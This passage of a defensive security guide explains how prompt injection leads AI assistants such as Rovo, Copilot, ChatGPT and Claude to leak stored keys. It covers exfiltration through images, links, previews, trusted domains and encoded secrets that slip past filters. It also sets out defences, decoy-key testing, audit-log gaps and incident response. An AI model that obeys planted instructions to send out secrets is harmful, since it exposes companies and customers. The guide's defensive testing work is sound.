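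ChatGPT combines several of these controls in one setting. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages, stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web, and disables its research and browsing agents. In a managed workspace, an administrator applies the setting by assigning people to a special role, but must still decide which connected applications may write, because the setting doesn't turn them off automatically. It also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI says the setting substantially reduces the risk but can't guarantee that no data gets out.

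### A test with a fake secret

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) compared several defences. They gave a model a made-up secret, told it to send the secret only to one trusted site, and asked it to summarise a web page. Mock tools recorded what the model tried to send without sending it. An attack counted as successful only if the model kept the secret when it read a clean page and leaked it when it read the attacker's version.

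The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four small open models, all of them old by now. GPT-4o resisted all 200 attempts in the first set, which used ten familiar kinds of attack, but it leaked the secret in 40 percent of attempts when the researchers disguised the leak as a routine technical step. Current models may well do better, but a defence outside the model doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack.

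The researchers then tried the disguised attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models, with different defences.

| Defence | Attacks that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate input channel for the web page | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions | 32.5% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% |
| Split between planner and reader | 0% |

SecAlign's rate was higher than the undefended model's, but with only 80 attempts for each, the difference is too small to show that the training made things worse. SecAlign blocked a standard attack in all 20 attempts, so the researchers probably set it up correctly. However, its developers trained it for text tasks, and here it had to control tools.

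Rahman and Kim acknowledge that both zeros follow from the design. The allow-list blocks every untrusted site, and in the split, the model that reads the page never has the secret. The more informative result is that, with the split, nine out of ten summaries of clean pages still contained the main facts. Ten summaries are too few for a precise figure (the true rate could plausibly be from 60 to 98 percent), and summarising is an easy case because the steps don't depend on what the page says.

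The researchers also tested a filter that searched outgoing text for the secret. When the attack told GPT-4o to encode the secret first, the filter only reduced the leak rate from 56.7 to 50 percent. An improved filter that could undo those encodings stopped all of these leaks, but a third of attempts succeeded when the researchers switched to encodings it hadn't been built for. A secret scanner on outgoing messages would have the same weakness. It is still useful against accidents, because an employee who pastes a key into a supplier's form hasn't encoded it.

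The test covered a single step, so it can't show what happens if an agent retries after a refusal or sends the key in pieces. A filter that looks for the whole key could miss the pieces, but an allow-list would still stop them from reaching an unlisted site.

### When a trusted site carries the data out

AgentFlayer got past a list of trusted sites by using storage that anyone can rent, and similar gaps have appeared in several other products.

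Claude Cowork could reach only a short list of sites, including Anthropic's own service. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how planted instructions made it send a customer's files to an attacker's account on that service. The transfer was allowed because the service was on the list and nothing checked whose account received the files. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, about an earlier version of the same weakness, suggests that the vendor allow traffic only to the logged-in user's account. Customers can't build that check themselves and can only turn off the feature or change which sites are on the list.

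A trusted service can also send data to other sites. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the employee's browser could load images only from approved sites. One of these belonged to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which would fetch an image from another address on request. Bing therefore passed the data on to the attacker, even though the browser had contacted only an approved site. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. Varonis, where Taler works, points out that the assistant itself had no internet access, so an administrator who checked only its browsing tool would have thought the data was safe.

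A trusted domain can also change owners. Willison describes how Salesforce's agent product had a trusted domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data there.

These cases suggest some checks for each site on the list:

- Can a stranger open an account there and read what arrives?
- Does the site redirect visitors or fetch other addresses for them?
- Does the expected company still own the domain?

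A payment provider's documentation site may pass these checks, but a general file-sharing service fails the first. The list should be as narrow as the software allows. Anthropic's tool for developers, for example, can limit the assistant to one section of a site, but listing a domain also includes all its subdomains.

An allow-list is a strong control for an assistant that needs only a few well-understood sites. It suits a research assistant less well, because useful pages could be on any site. It also can't stop a leak through the company's own ticket system, as in Cato's demonstration.

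### Refuse addresses that the model composed

If an assistant must read the open web, its vendor can restrict which exact addresses it opens. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check based on an index of public web pages, which a separate program builds without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT can open an address automatically if it is in the index. Otherwise, the software has the model try another site or shows the user a warning. An assistant usually leaks a key by opening an address that contains it. The check stops this because such an address shouldn't be in the index.

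OpenAI chose this check over a list of reputable sites partly because such sites can redirect visitors elsewhere. It also worried that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would click through without reading them. The chosen check can also cause unnecessary warnings, for example when a page is new or private.

Anthropic uses a different rule for Claude's chat product, which may open only addresses that the user typed or a web search returned. Willison (2026) reports that in July, Ayush Paul found Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. A specially built site used this to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude's page-opening tool from following links on the pages it opens.

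Checking exact addresses still leaves a small leak, because an attacker can learn something from which page the assistant visits. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement but explains that this leak remains possible with OpenAI's index. Choosing one of N pages conveys at most log₂ N bits. A random key of 32 letters and digits contains about 190 bits, so an attacker with 1,000 indexed pages would need at least 20 visits to learn all of it. If the software allowed only five visits per conversation, the attacker would learn at most about 50 bits and have no realistic chance of guessing the rest.

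Companies that build their own assistants can set such a limit. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says that developers can cap the number of pages Claude opens per request, but there is no cap by default. Developers also need to be careful where they put outside text, because the tool accepts any address in the user's message, and Willison notes that many applications insert untrusted text there. If a developer pastes a customer's ticket into that message, the tool would accept every address in the ticket.

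Vendors also have to apply these checks in every product. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps once lacked a protection that OpenAI had already added elsewhere in ChatGPT. An administrator should therefore ask about each app employees use.

### Images, links and previews

Blocking outside images takes little away from an assistant that mostly answers from a wiki, since it can still show images stored inside the company. The software has to block outside images before any part of the answer appears on the screen. In SearchLeak, Microsoft's filter made the image harmless only after Copilot had finished its answer, but the browser had already requested the image while the answer was still appearing.

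Links are harder to remove because people use them to check sources. A vendor can keep links to the company's own pages and to pages returned by a search, and remove or flag the rest. After the flaw in its agent product, Salesforce added a "Trusted URLs" feature that stops the agent from generating links to untrusted sites. A warning needs to show the full address, because the site's name alone wouldn't reveal a key at the end of the link.

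Link previews make links more dangerous because data can leak without a click. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes this risk for agents that employees use through chat applications such as Slack and Telegram. When an agent posts a link, the application may immediately fetch the page to show its title and picture, and that request sends any data in the link's address to the site. Previews were on by default for OpenClaw, a popular agent, in Telegram.

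The chat application's maker has to provide a way to turn link previews off, and the agent's developer has to use it. Willison (2024) cites Johann Rehberger's advice that programs posting to Slack can disable previews for their own messages. Previews of links from colleagues still work. An administrator who can't find such a setting can post a harmless link to a company-owned page through the assistant and check the page's log to see whether the chat application fetched it.

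### Show the whole message before approval

Settings for connectors that can write vary by product. PromptArmor's survey of administrator controls found that Claude lets administrators allow or block each tool, or require approval before use. ChatGPT lets them make an application read-only or choose which actions to allow. They can also decide what happens when an application gains new actions, which matters because a connector that can't send data today may be able to after an update. For Copilot, PromptArmor lists only controls for enabling each source and limiting who can see it.

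OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the result of each action when deciding whether to allow it. Adding a note to a private project is less risky than commenting on a ticket that a customer can read, even if both use the same connector.

Approval protects a key only if it covers the exact message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves this with a small example. An employee approves a reply, but the software records only that the assistant may use its sending tool once. Planted instructions then make the model send private data before the reply goes out. This uses up the approval, so the software refuses to send the employee's reply. If the approval covers the exact text and recipient, the software refuses to send the private data.

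The approval screen should show the full text, every recipient, any attachments and the complete address of each link. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a similar step for web requests. When the software detects that an address would send out information from the conversation, it either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

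Exceptions for apparently harmless messages can undo this protection. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Opening an email that contained external images could send data to the attacker. That data could include download links that worked without a login, giving the attacker whole files.

Approval also takes time. Checking 10,000 help desk replies a month at 20 seconds each would take about 56 hours. Support staff who already read each draft before sending it lose little time. But someone asked to approve every search and page view will soon stop reading, so it is better to reserve approval for messages that leave the company. A tired reader could also mistake an encoded key for an ordinary reference number.

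### Keep private pages and outgoing messages in separate assistants

A company can avoid much of this checking by giving different assistants different connectors. One assistant reads the internal wiki but can't browse the web, load outside images or use tools that write data. Another reads and answers tickets but can search only help pages written for customers. Instructions planted in a ticket then reach an assistant that can't open the payments setup page. If an employee pastes the ticket into the wiki assistant, that assistant can find the key but has no tool to send it out.

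An administrator can set this up if the product allows separate connectors for different agents or groups. Support workers who need an internal detail to answer a customer then have to ask the wiki assistant and write that part of the reply themselves, and they could still copy a key by mistake.

A vendor can achieve something similar within a single assistant by removing the assistant's tools for sending data before it reads anything from a stranger. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that planted instructions then can't cause additional leaks, as long as the software never gives the tools back. If the software removes the tools only after the assistant has read the stranger's text, the assistant may already have sent something.

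The proof assumes that a trusted program fixes the steps of the task in advance. It doesn't cover assistants whose model chooses each tool call as it goes, or tools run by the attacker, such as a search engine that could read the query. The assistant also can't answer a ticket after reading it, so this method suits summaries better than help desk work.

### Separate the planner from the reader

If one assistant must both read and answer tickets, its vendor can split the work between two models. Willison proposed this design in 2023 and called it the Dual LLM pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues developed it into CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL adds tags that record where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

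Suppose a support worker asks such an assistant to answer a ticket:

1. The planner, a model that sees the worker's request but not the ticket, writes a short program. It lists the steps, such as opening the ticket, finding the customer's question, searching for an answer and posting a reply.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and opens the ticket. It stores the text without showing it to the planner.
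3. The reader, a model without any tools, extracts the customer's question from the text.
4. The software tags the question, the search results and the draft reply with their sources and permitted readers.
5. Before posting the reply, the software checks that the customer may read everything that went into it.

Planted instructions in the ticket can't add a step, because the planner has already written the program, but they can still make the reader give a false answer. If the reader falsely reports that the customer wants to know how the payments test environment is set up, the search may return the page with the key. Without tags, the assistant could then post the key in its reply, even though it followed the planner's program.

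The tags prevent this with a rule that *Flowsh* (2026) also uses. Text derived from several sources may go only to people who can read all of them. The customer and the support staff can read the ticket, but only employees can read the setup page. Only support staff can read both, so the software refuses to send the reply to the customer. Ordinary access control let the key through because it lacked this check.

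*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies a similar idea without trying to recognise the secret in the outgoing text. Its software tracks which private records the agent has read and checks each outgoing message against all the records it may derive from, so encoding or paraphrasing a key doesn't help the attacker.

### What the split costs

Strict tags also block useful replies. If the setup page contains a harmless sentence that would solve the customer's problem, the assistant can't use it without special permission. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that tags can spread until every piece of data carries every restriction and the assistant can't send anything. A person can approve exceptions, or the company can move harmless instructions to a page that customers may read.

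Planning in advance causes further failures because the planner has to write its program before it sees what the tools return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to others, and found that it reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better models may make the design more practical.

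The loss is greater with small models that a company might run on its own computers. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open models, most of them small, on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 59.4% |
| Progent | 4.9% | 43.8% |
| IPIGuard | 3.1% | 40.1% |
| DRIFT | 1.5% | 35.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% |
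| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% |

Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT have the agent's own model write the rules or plan that the software enforces, and small models often wrote rules that let attacks through. With CaMeL, a bad program usually failed to run, so the agent failed the task instead of leaking data. For one model, this happened in 68 percent of attempts.

Xu and colleagues designed CapLite, which takes its rules from the tools' descriptions. The planner commits to every writing action before the agent reads anything, and the software allows an action only if the user's request names the recipient. The same rule applies to web addresses, even for tools that only read. This would block a request to an attacker's server, but CapLite doesn't restrict what a message to an approved recipient can contain. If a support worker asks for a reply to a particular ticket that an attacker filed, the reply could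 still leak a key, so a help desk would also need CaMeL's tags.

The protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL separately on three agents and planted instructions in a database. A coordinating agent included text from the database in its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. In their wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. The fix lowered success on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

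The same mistake is possible with the separate wiki and ticket assistants. If the ticket assistant can query the wiki assistant automatically, a customer's planted instructions can again cause a key to appear in a reply. The administrator should leave that connection out or have a support worker check everything that passes through it. An administrator can't add CaMeL to Rovo or Copilot, because the vendor would have to change how the assistant plans its work.

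## Test with decoy keys, watch the logs and respond to a leak

An administrator can't see how Rovo or Copilot plans its work, but can put a decoy key on a page and find out whether the assistant leaks it. A decoy key, also called a honeytoken, grants no access and raises an alarm when somebody tries to use it. A common kind is a real Amazon Web Services key for an account with no permissions. Amazon denies every request made with it, and the record of the attempt triggers the alarm.

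### Set up the pages, the account and the destination

The tester puts a different decoy key on each of three pages: one open to all staff, one for engineers, and one that the test account has no permission to open. If the assistant returns the third decoy, the permissions have failed. Because each decoy is different, an alarm shows which page the key came from.

The test account should be able to read the first two pages and very little else. An ordinary employee's access is right for checking what the assistant can find, but using it to test what gets out could leak real documents along with the decoy. The test should send data to a web server that the company owns and whose log the tester can read, because the operator of a free logging site could read everything that arrives.

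In *New 'Rovo: Atlassian's Secure AI Architecture Whitepaper v2'*, David Cross, Atlassian's chief information security officer, advises customers to try Rovo in a sandbox (a separate Atlassian environment for trials) before rolling it out. Administrators can copy live data into the sandbox, but this would also copy the stored keys, so an empty one is safer. The sandbox's connectors and permissions may differ from the ones staff use, so administrators still need to run a final round of tests in the live workspace.

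Before the first trial, the tester should visit the destination from a browser and use each decoy key once. If the visit doesn't appear in the server's log or no alarm arrives, a lack of log entries or alarms in later trials wouldn't show that nothing leaked. The security team should know when the test is running, or it may mistake the alarms for a real theft.

The tester should also decide in advance what counts as a leak. Otherwise they may be tempted to record a pass when the assistant fetched the key but happened not to send it.

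| Result | Evidence | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The answer cites the page or repeats a fact from it | Access to the page |
| Shown | The decoy appears in the answer | Redaction in the chat |
| Sent | The decoy reaches the company's server, or a ticket or message that an outsider could read | The route outward |
| Used | The alarm goes off although the tester didn't try the key | The agent's tools, or a leak nobody expected |

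An unexplained request to the server counts as "sent" even if the key isn't visible in it, because the model may have encoded the key.

### Try each way in and each way out

Planted instructions can arrive through a link that pre-fills the chat prompt, an uploaded file, a shared document, an outsider's ticket or a calendar invitation. A key can then leak through opening a web address, loading an image, showing a link, previewing a link, running a browsing agent or writing through a connector. Testing every pair of these five entries and six exits would take 30 tests, but testing each one separately takes only 11.

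To test an entry, the tester plants a harmless instruction there, such as one to include a made-up word in the answer, and then asks the assistant an ordinary question about the item. If the model follows the instruction, an attacker's text could steer it from the same place. To test an exit, the tester asks the assistant directly to send the decoy key to the company's server. If the key arrives, anyone who manages to steer the model can use that exit.

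A direct request can give a misleading result, though. The model may refuse because the string looks like a key, even though the tool would have sent it. Repeating the test with a harmless phrase helps to distinguish the model's refusal from a technical block. A product may also open an address that the user typed but reject the same address when it comes from a document, as Claude's chat product does. The tester should therefore test the most worrying pairs of source and tool from start to finish, such as a customer's ticket and the tool that replies to tickets.

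Varonis recommends testing periodically. A vendor can change the model or add a tool without the customer touching a setting, so the company should repeat the tests after every announced update or new connector, and on a fixed schedule to catch unannounced changes.

### What a clean result proves

A single leak proves that a route is open, but proving that it is closed is much harder, because a model may refuse an instruction many times and then follow it.

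A tester who sees no leak in 100 independent trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the attack's success rate is below about 3 percent for the case tested. If the attack succeeds with probability p on each trial, the chance of no leak in 100 trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 3 percent.

| Trials without a leak | Upper 95% bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
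| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The bound applies to one pair of entry and exit points. If the tester spreads 100 trials over 20 pairs, each pair gets only five, and a pair that shows no leak in those five could still leak almost half the time. It makes more sense to use most of the trials on the pairs that an outsider can reach most easily.

The bound is also weak evidence about attacks the tester didn't write. A company's own test uses fixed attacks, and in the IterInject experiments attackers did much better when they adapted.

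Tests of controls in ordinary software need fewer repetitions. An allow-list that rejects an unlisted address will normally reject it every time, so the tester can try different kinds of address instead, including redirects and subdomains.

### Leave some decoys in place as alarms

Staff have no reason to use a decoy key, so the company can leave it on its page after the test and investigate whenever the alarm goes off. *PHANTOM* (2026), which proposes a way to generate more convincing decoys, explains that they keep working after a theft. A company that missed the theft can still learn about it when the thief tries the key. Atlassian's security staff have long worked with decoys, and *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) describes their system for deploying Amazon decoys in large numbers.

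Suppose the invented company adds 10 decoys to the 120 live keys in its wiki. A thief who tries one key at random has an 8 percent chance of picking a decoy (10 ÷ 130). The chance of picking at least one rises to 94 percent if the thief tries 30 keys. Decoys are therefore good at catching people like the Drift thieves, who searched the stolen data for every credential they could find. They do little against someone who asks the assistant for the payments key and takes only that. Decoys become more effective as the company removes real keys. With only 18 live keys left, a single random pick would have a 36 percent chance of hitting a decoy.

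Some thieves can recognise decoys. According to *PHANTOM*, attackers can tune scanners such as TruffleHog and Gitleaks to flag keys whose randomness or naming differs from that of a company's real credentials. A decoy should therefore follow the company's naming habits and sit in believable text. Frichette (2025), in *Sweet Deception*, says some providers of Amazon decoys can be identified by the account names attached to the keys. He also warns that some requests to Amazon never reach CloudTrail, its activity log, so an alarm that relies on CloudTrail can miss them. Defenders can also check Amazon's separate record of when each key was last used.

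The company should keep its list of decoys somewhere the assistant can't read, or an intruder could ask the assistant for it. It should also keep decoys out of emergency instructions, where an engineer might lose time on a command that won't work.

### Four kinds of log

PromptArmor's attack on Rovo left no trace in the chat, so an investigator can't rely on it to reconstruct such a theft. They need logs of the assistant's activity, the pages it read, the requests it sent and the key's use at the service that issued it.

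| Log | Rovo | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant activity | Start of a chat with an agent, with reported gaps | User, time, application and message IDs |
| Content read | No event listed for Rovo's own chat | Files, emails and other items |
| Outgoing requests | No event listed for Rovo's own chat | A marker that Copilot used web search |
| Use of the key | In the log of the service that issued it | In the log of the service that issued it |

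### What Atlassian records about Rovo

The Rovo entries in Atlassian's list of audit log events cover chats started with agents, tools used through the MCP server, and changes to agents, bookmarks, definitions and connectors. None covers the text of a question, the pages Rovo read or the web addresses it opened. After an attack like PromptArmor's, an investigator might find only that an employee had started a chat. *Monitor Rovo using insights*, Atlassian's training page for administrators, therefore overstates the log's usefulness when it describes the log as tracking all Rovo-related activity and recommends it as the main record for investigations.

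Even that entry may be missing. Atlassian's *Rovo Audit log*, a request on its public tracker, states that Rovo activity is "not consistently captured". Another Atlassian tracker entry reports that AI actions in Jira and Confluence don't appear as separate events, and gives no workaround. In *Audit logs request*, a community forum post from July, Livara (2026) asked for a log of Rovo prompts. An Atlassian employee replied that some logs were not available in Confluence and pointed to other logs, but identified none that contained prompts. An administrator can check what the company's log records by starting a chat from the test account and looking for it in the log a few minutes later.

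Other assistants may leave a better record than Atlassian's own. When one connects through the MCP server, Atlassian logs every tool call with the tool's name, the action and the user. But if the assistant signs in with an API token, the log may show a shared service account instead of the person who asked.

Administrators can see in the audit log when a colleague sets up a connector for the company, but not when an employee links a personal account to it, according to Atlassian's *Add Audit Log events for individual user authorizations of Rovo third-party connectors*. After a theft, investigators may therefore have to ask the employee which applications Rovo could read.

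The log also has to be running before the theft. Atlassian's *View audit log activities* explains that the organisation-wide log requires a Guard subscription or an Enterprise plan, and that upgrading doesn't recover earlier events. Administrators can stop storing particular types of event (Atlassian, 2025), so it is worth checking that nobody has switched off the ones the company needs.

In June 2026, Nat announced enhanced logs that will track who invoked Rovo, what it did, which policies it triggered and what they blocked or redacted. The announcement doesn't specify whether "what it did" includes every page read and every address opened. A company can find out by repeating the decoy test and comparing the new log with what happened.

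### What Microsoft records about Copilot

Copilot's audit records are more useful for tracing a stolen key. According to Microsoft, they identify the user, the time and the application, and list the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed. They also flag each item in which Microsoft's software detected planted instructions, as well as suspected jailbreaks. Microsoft creates these records automatically if the company has auditing switched on.

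The records contain IDs for the messages but not their text. Microsoft (2026) published a playbook in June for investigating Copilot activity. TechInformed reports that the playbook directs investigators to Microsoft's eDiscovery tool, which companies use to collect evidence for legal cases, or to a separate tool for monitoring AI use. Microsoft says the monitoring tool can show prompts and responses if the administrator has already set up the right permissions and policies.

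The playbook also warns against reading too much into a single signal. A jailbreak flag marks a possible attempt, not a confirmed attack. More than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour is unusual enough to check, but a heavy user or an automated task could also cause it.

Even a detailed log can miss file access. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes a gap that Zack Korman found in July 2025. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot returned the contents but the audit log didn't record the access. A dishonest employee could have used this to read a file of passwords unnoticed. It could also happen by accident, and Korman discovered it while testing a product that relied on the log. Michael Bargury, one of the researchers behind AgentFlayer, had reported the same problem a year earlier.

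Microsoft fixed the gap in August 2025 but told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test after the fix in which the record included the files Copilot had reviewed. For earlier dates, a file's absence from the log doesn't prove that Copilot didn't read it.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports a similar problem in Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. In August 2025, four kinds of change to an agent left no record. Someone allowed to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off its conversation log, published the changes and extracted its data as an anonymous visitor, all without a trace. Microsoft fixed the logging by October, but when Datadog tested again in November, two of the four kinds of change were missing from the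 logs. Logging for those two was still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem.

A company should therefore check the logs each time it repeats the decoy test. Datadog waited 24 hours before concluding that an event was missing, which is sensible because some entries arrive late.

### How soon thieves use a stolen key

Most measurements come from keys that researchers deliberately exposed in public. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes how Clutch Security put Amazon keys on code-sharing sites and forums. For *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), CyberDesserts left decoys on a public server for five days. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* covers a real intrusion in November 2025 by an attacker who found test credentials in public cloud storage.

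| Where the key was | What was measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Public server (CyberDesserts) | From reading the key to first use | About 30 to 105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh |
| GitHub and Docker Hub (Clutch) | From publication to misuse | Minutes |
| PyPI, Pastebin and Postman's forum (Clutch) | From publication to misuse | Hours |
| GitLab, Stack Overflow, Reddit and others (Clutch) | From publication to misuse | One to five days |
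| npm and private GitHub snippets (Clutch) | From publication to misuse | No misuse seen |
| Public cloud storage (Hackread) | Time to gain full control | Eight minutes |

Clutch's times include the wait until somebody found the key. An attacker who steals a key through an assistant has no such wait, because the key arrives at a server the attacker is already watching. The CyberDesserts times are therefore the better guide, although they come from only seven cases involving automated thieves. A person who steals one company's key through Rovo might use it at once or save it for later.

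At that speed, an alarm may come too late to prevent the first use. CyberDesserts notes that CloudTrail typically delivers events 5 to 15 minutes after they happen. Quick revocation can still limit the damage. In one of the cases, the thief spent six minutes testing the key on Amazon's identity, storage, email and messaging services, presumably to find out what it could access.

Taking down the page where a key appeared doesn't stop others from using the key. In the CyberDesserts test, machines that had never visited the server were still trying one of the keys at least 17 hours after the researchers had shut the server down, so someone must have passed the key on.

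### What to do after a suspected theft

1. Revoke the key.
2. Preserve the logs and a copy of the planted text.
3. Check how anyone has used the key at the service that issued it.
4. List what else the affected employee could read.
5. Remove the planted text.
6. Notify the people affected.

After a suspected theft, the owner should normally revoke the key first, even if that causes an outage. The owner shouldn't wait for proof of misuse, and TechInformed reports that Microsoft's playbook also calls for dealing with an exposed credential even when there is no matching activity. The owner also shouldn't rely on the provider to step in. Amazon "quarantines" keys it finds exposed, but Help Net Security explains that this limits only some of what a thief can create. If the theft may still be going on, an administrator should also suspend the assistant for the affected account.

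Evidence should be preserved quickly because some of it expires. Atlassian stores Rovo chats for 30 days, and users can ask for their history to be deleted sooner, so someone should ask the employee not to delete anything. The organisation's audit log lasts up to a year. Atlassian's internal logs might show which addresses Rovo opened, but according to a request on Atlassian's tracker, the company doesn't publish how long it keeps them, so the customer should ask for them on the first day. The customer should also involve its legal department, because Office 365 for IT Pros warns that a court could demand the files named in Copilot's records.

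The check at the provider should start from the earliest moment the key could have leaked, which may be long before anyone noticed. Requests from unfamiliar addresses are one sign of misuse. For Amazon keys, CyberDesserts also suggests looking for one address that uses the same key on at least three of those four services within ten minutes. Investigators should also look for new accounts and keys, since revoking the stolen key doesn't disable anything the thief created with it. An empty log soon after the theft is weak evidence that the key wasn't misused, because entries may not have appeared yet.

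How much else the company has to replace depends on its logs. Copilot's log lists the items it accessed during the suspicious conversation, so investigators can start from those. Rovo's log doesn't list them, so investigators should assume that the attacker could have taken anything the employee could read. In the invented company, that would be 84 live keys before the clean-up and about 13 after it. The company could realistically replace 13 keys in a day, but probably not 84.

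Once investigators have a copy, they should delete the planted text and search other tickets, files and pages for it. The index can lag behind the deletion, so the tester should then ask the assistant about the item again. Colleagues who asked about the item before the deletion may have leaked data too, so their conversations need the same checks.

The people to notify include the key's owner, the employee, and any customers or partners whose data the key gave access to. Contracts and data protection law may set deadlines. The notice should list what recipients need to replace, which Salesloft's early alert about Drift did not do.

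The assistant's vendor also needs a copy of the planted text, since the same attack may work on its other customers. But a vendor may be slow to respond, as Atlassian was to PromptArmor, so the company should use its own settings to block the leak path as far as it can.
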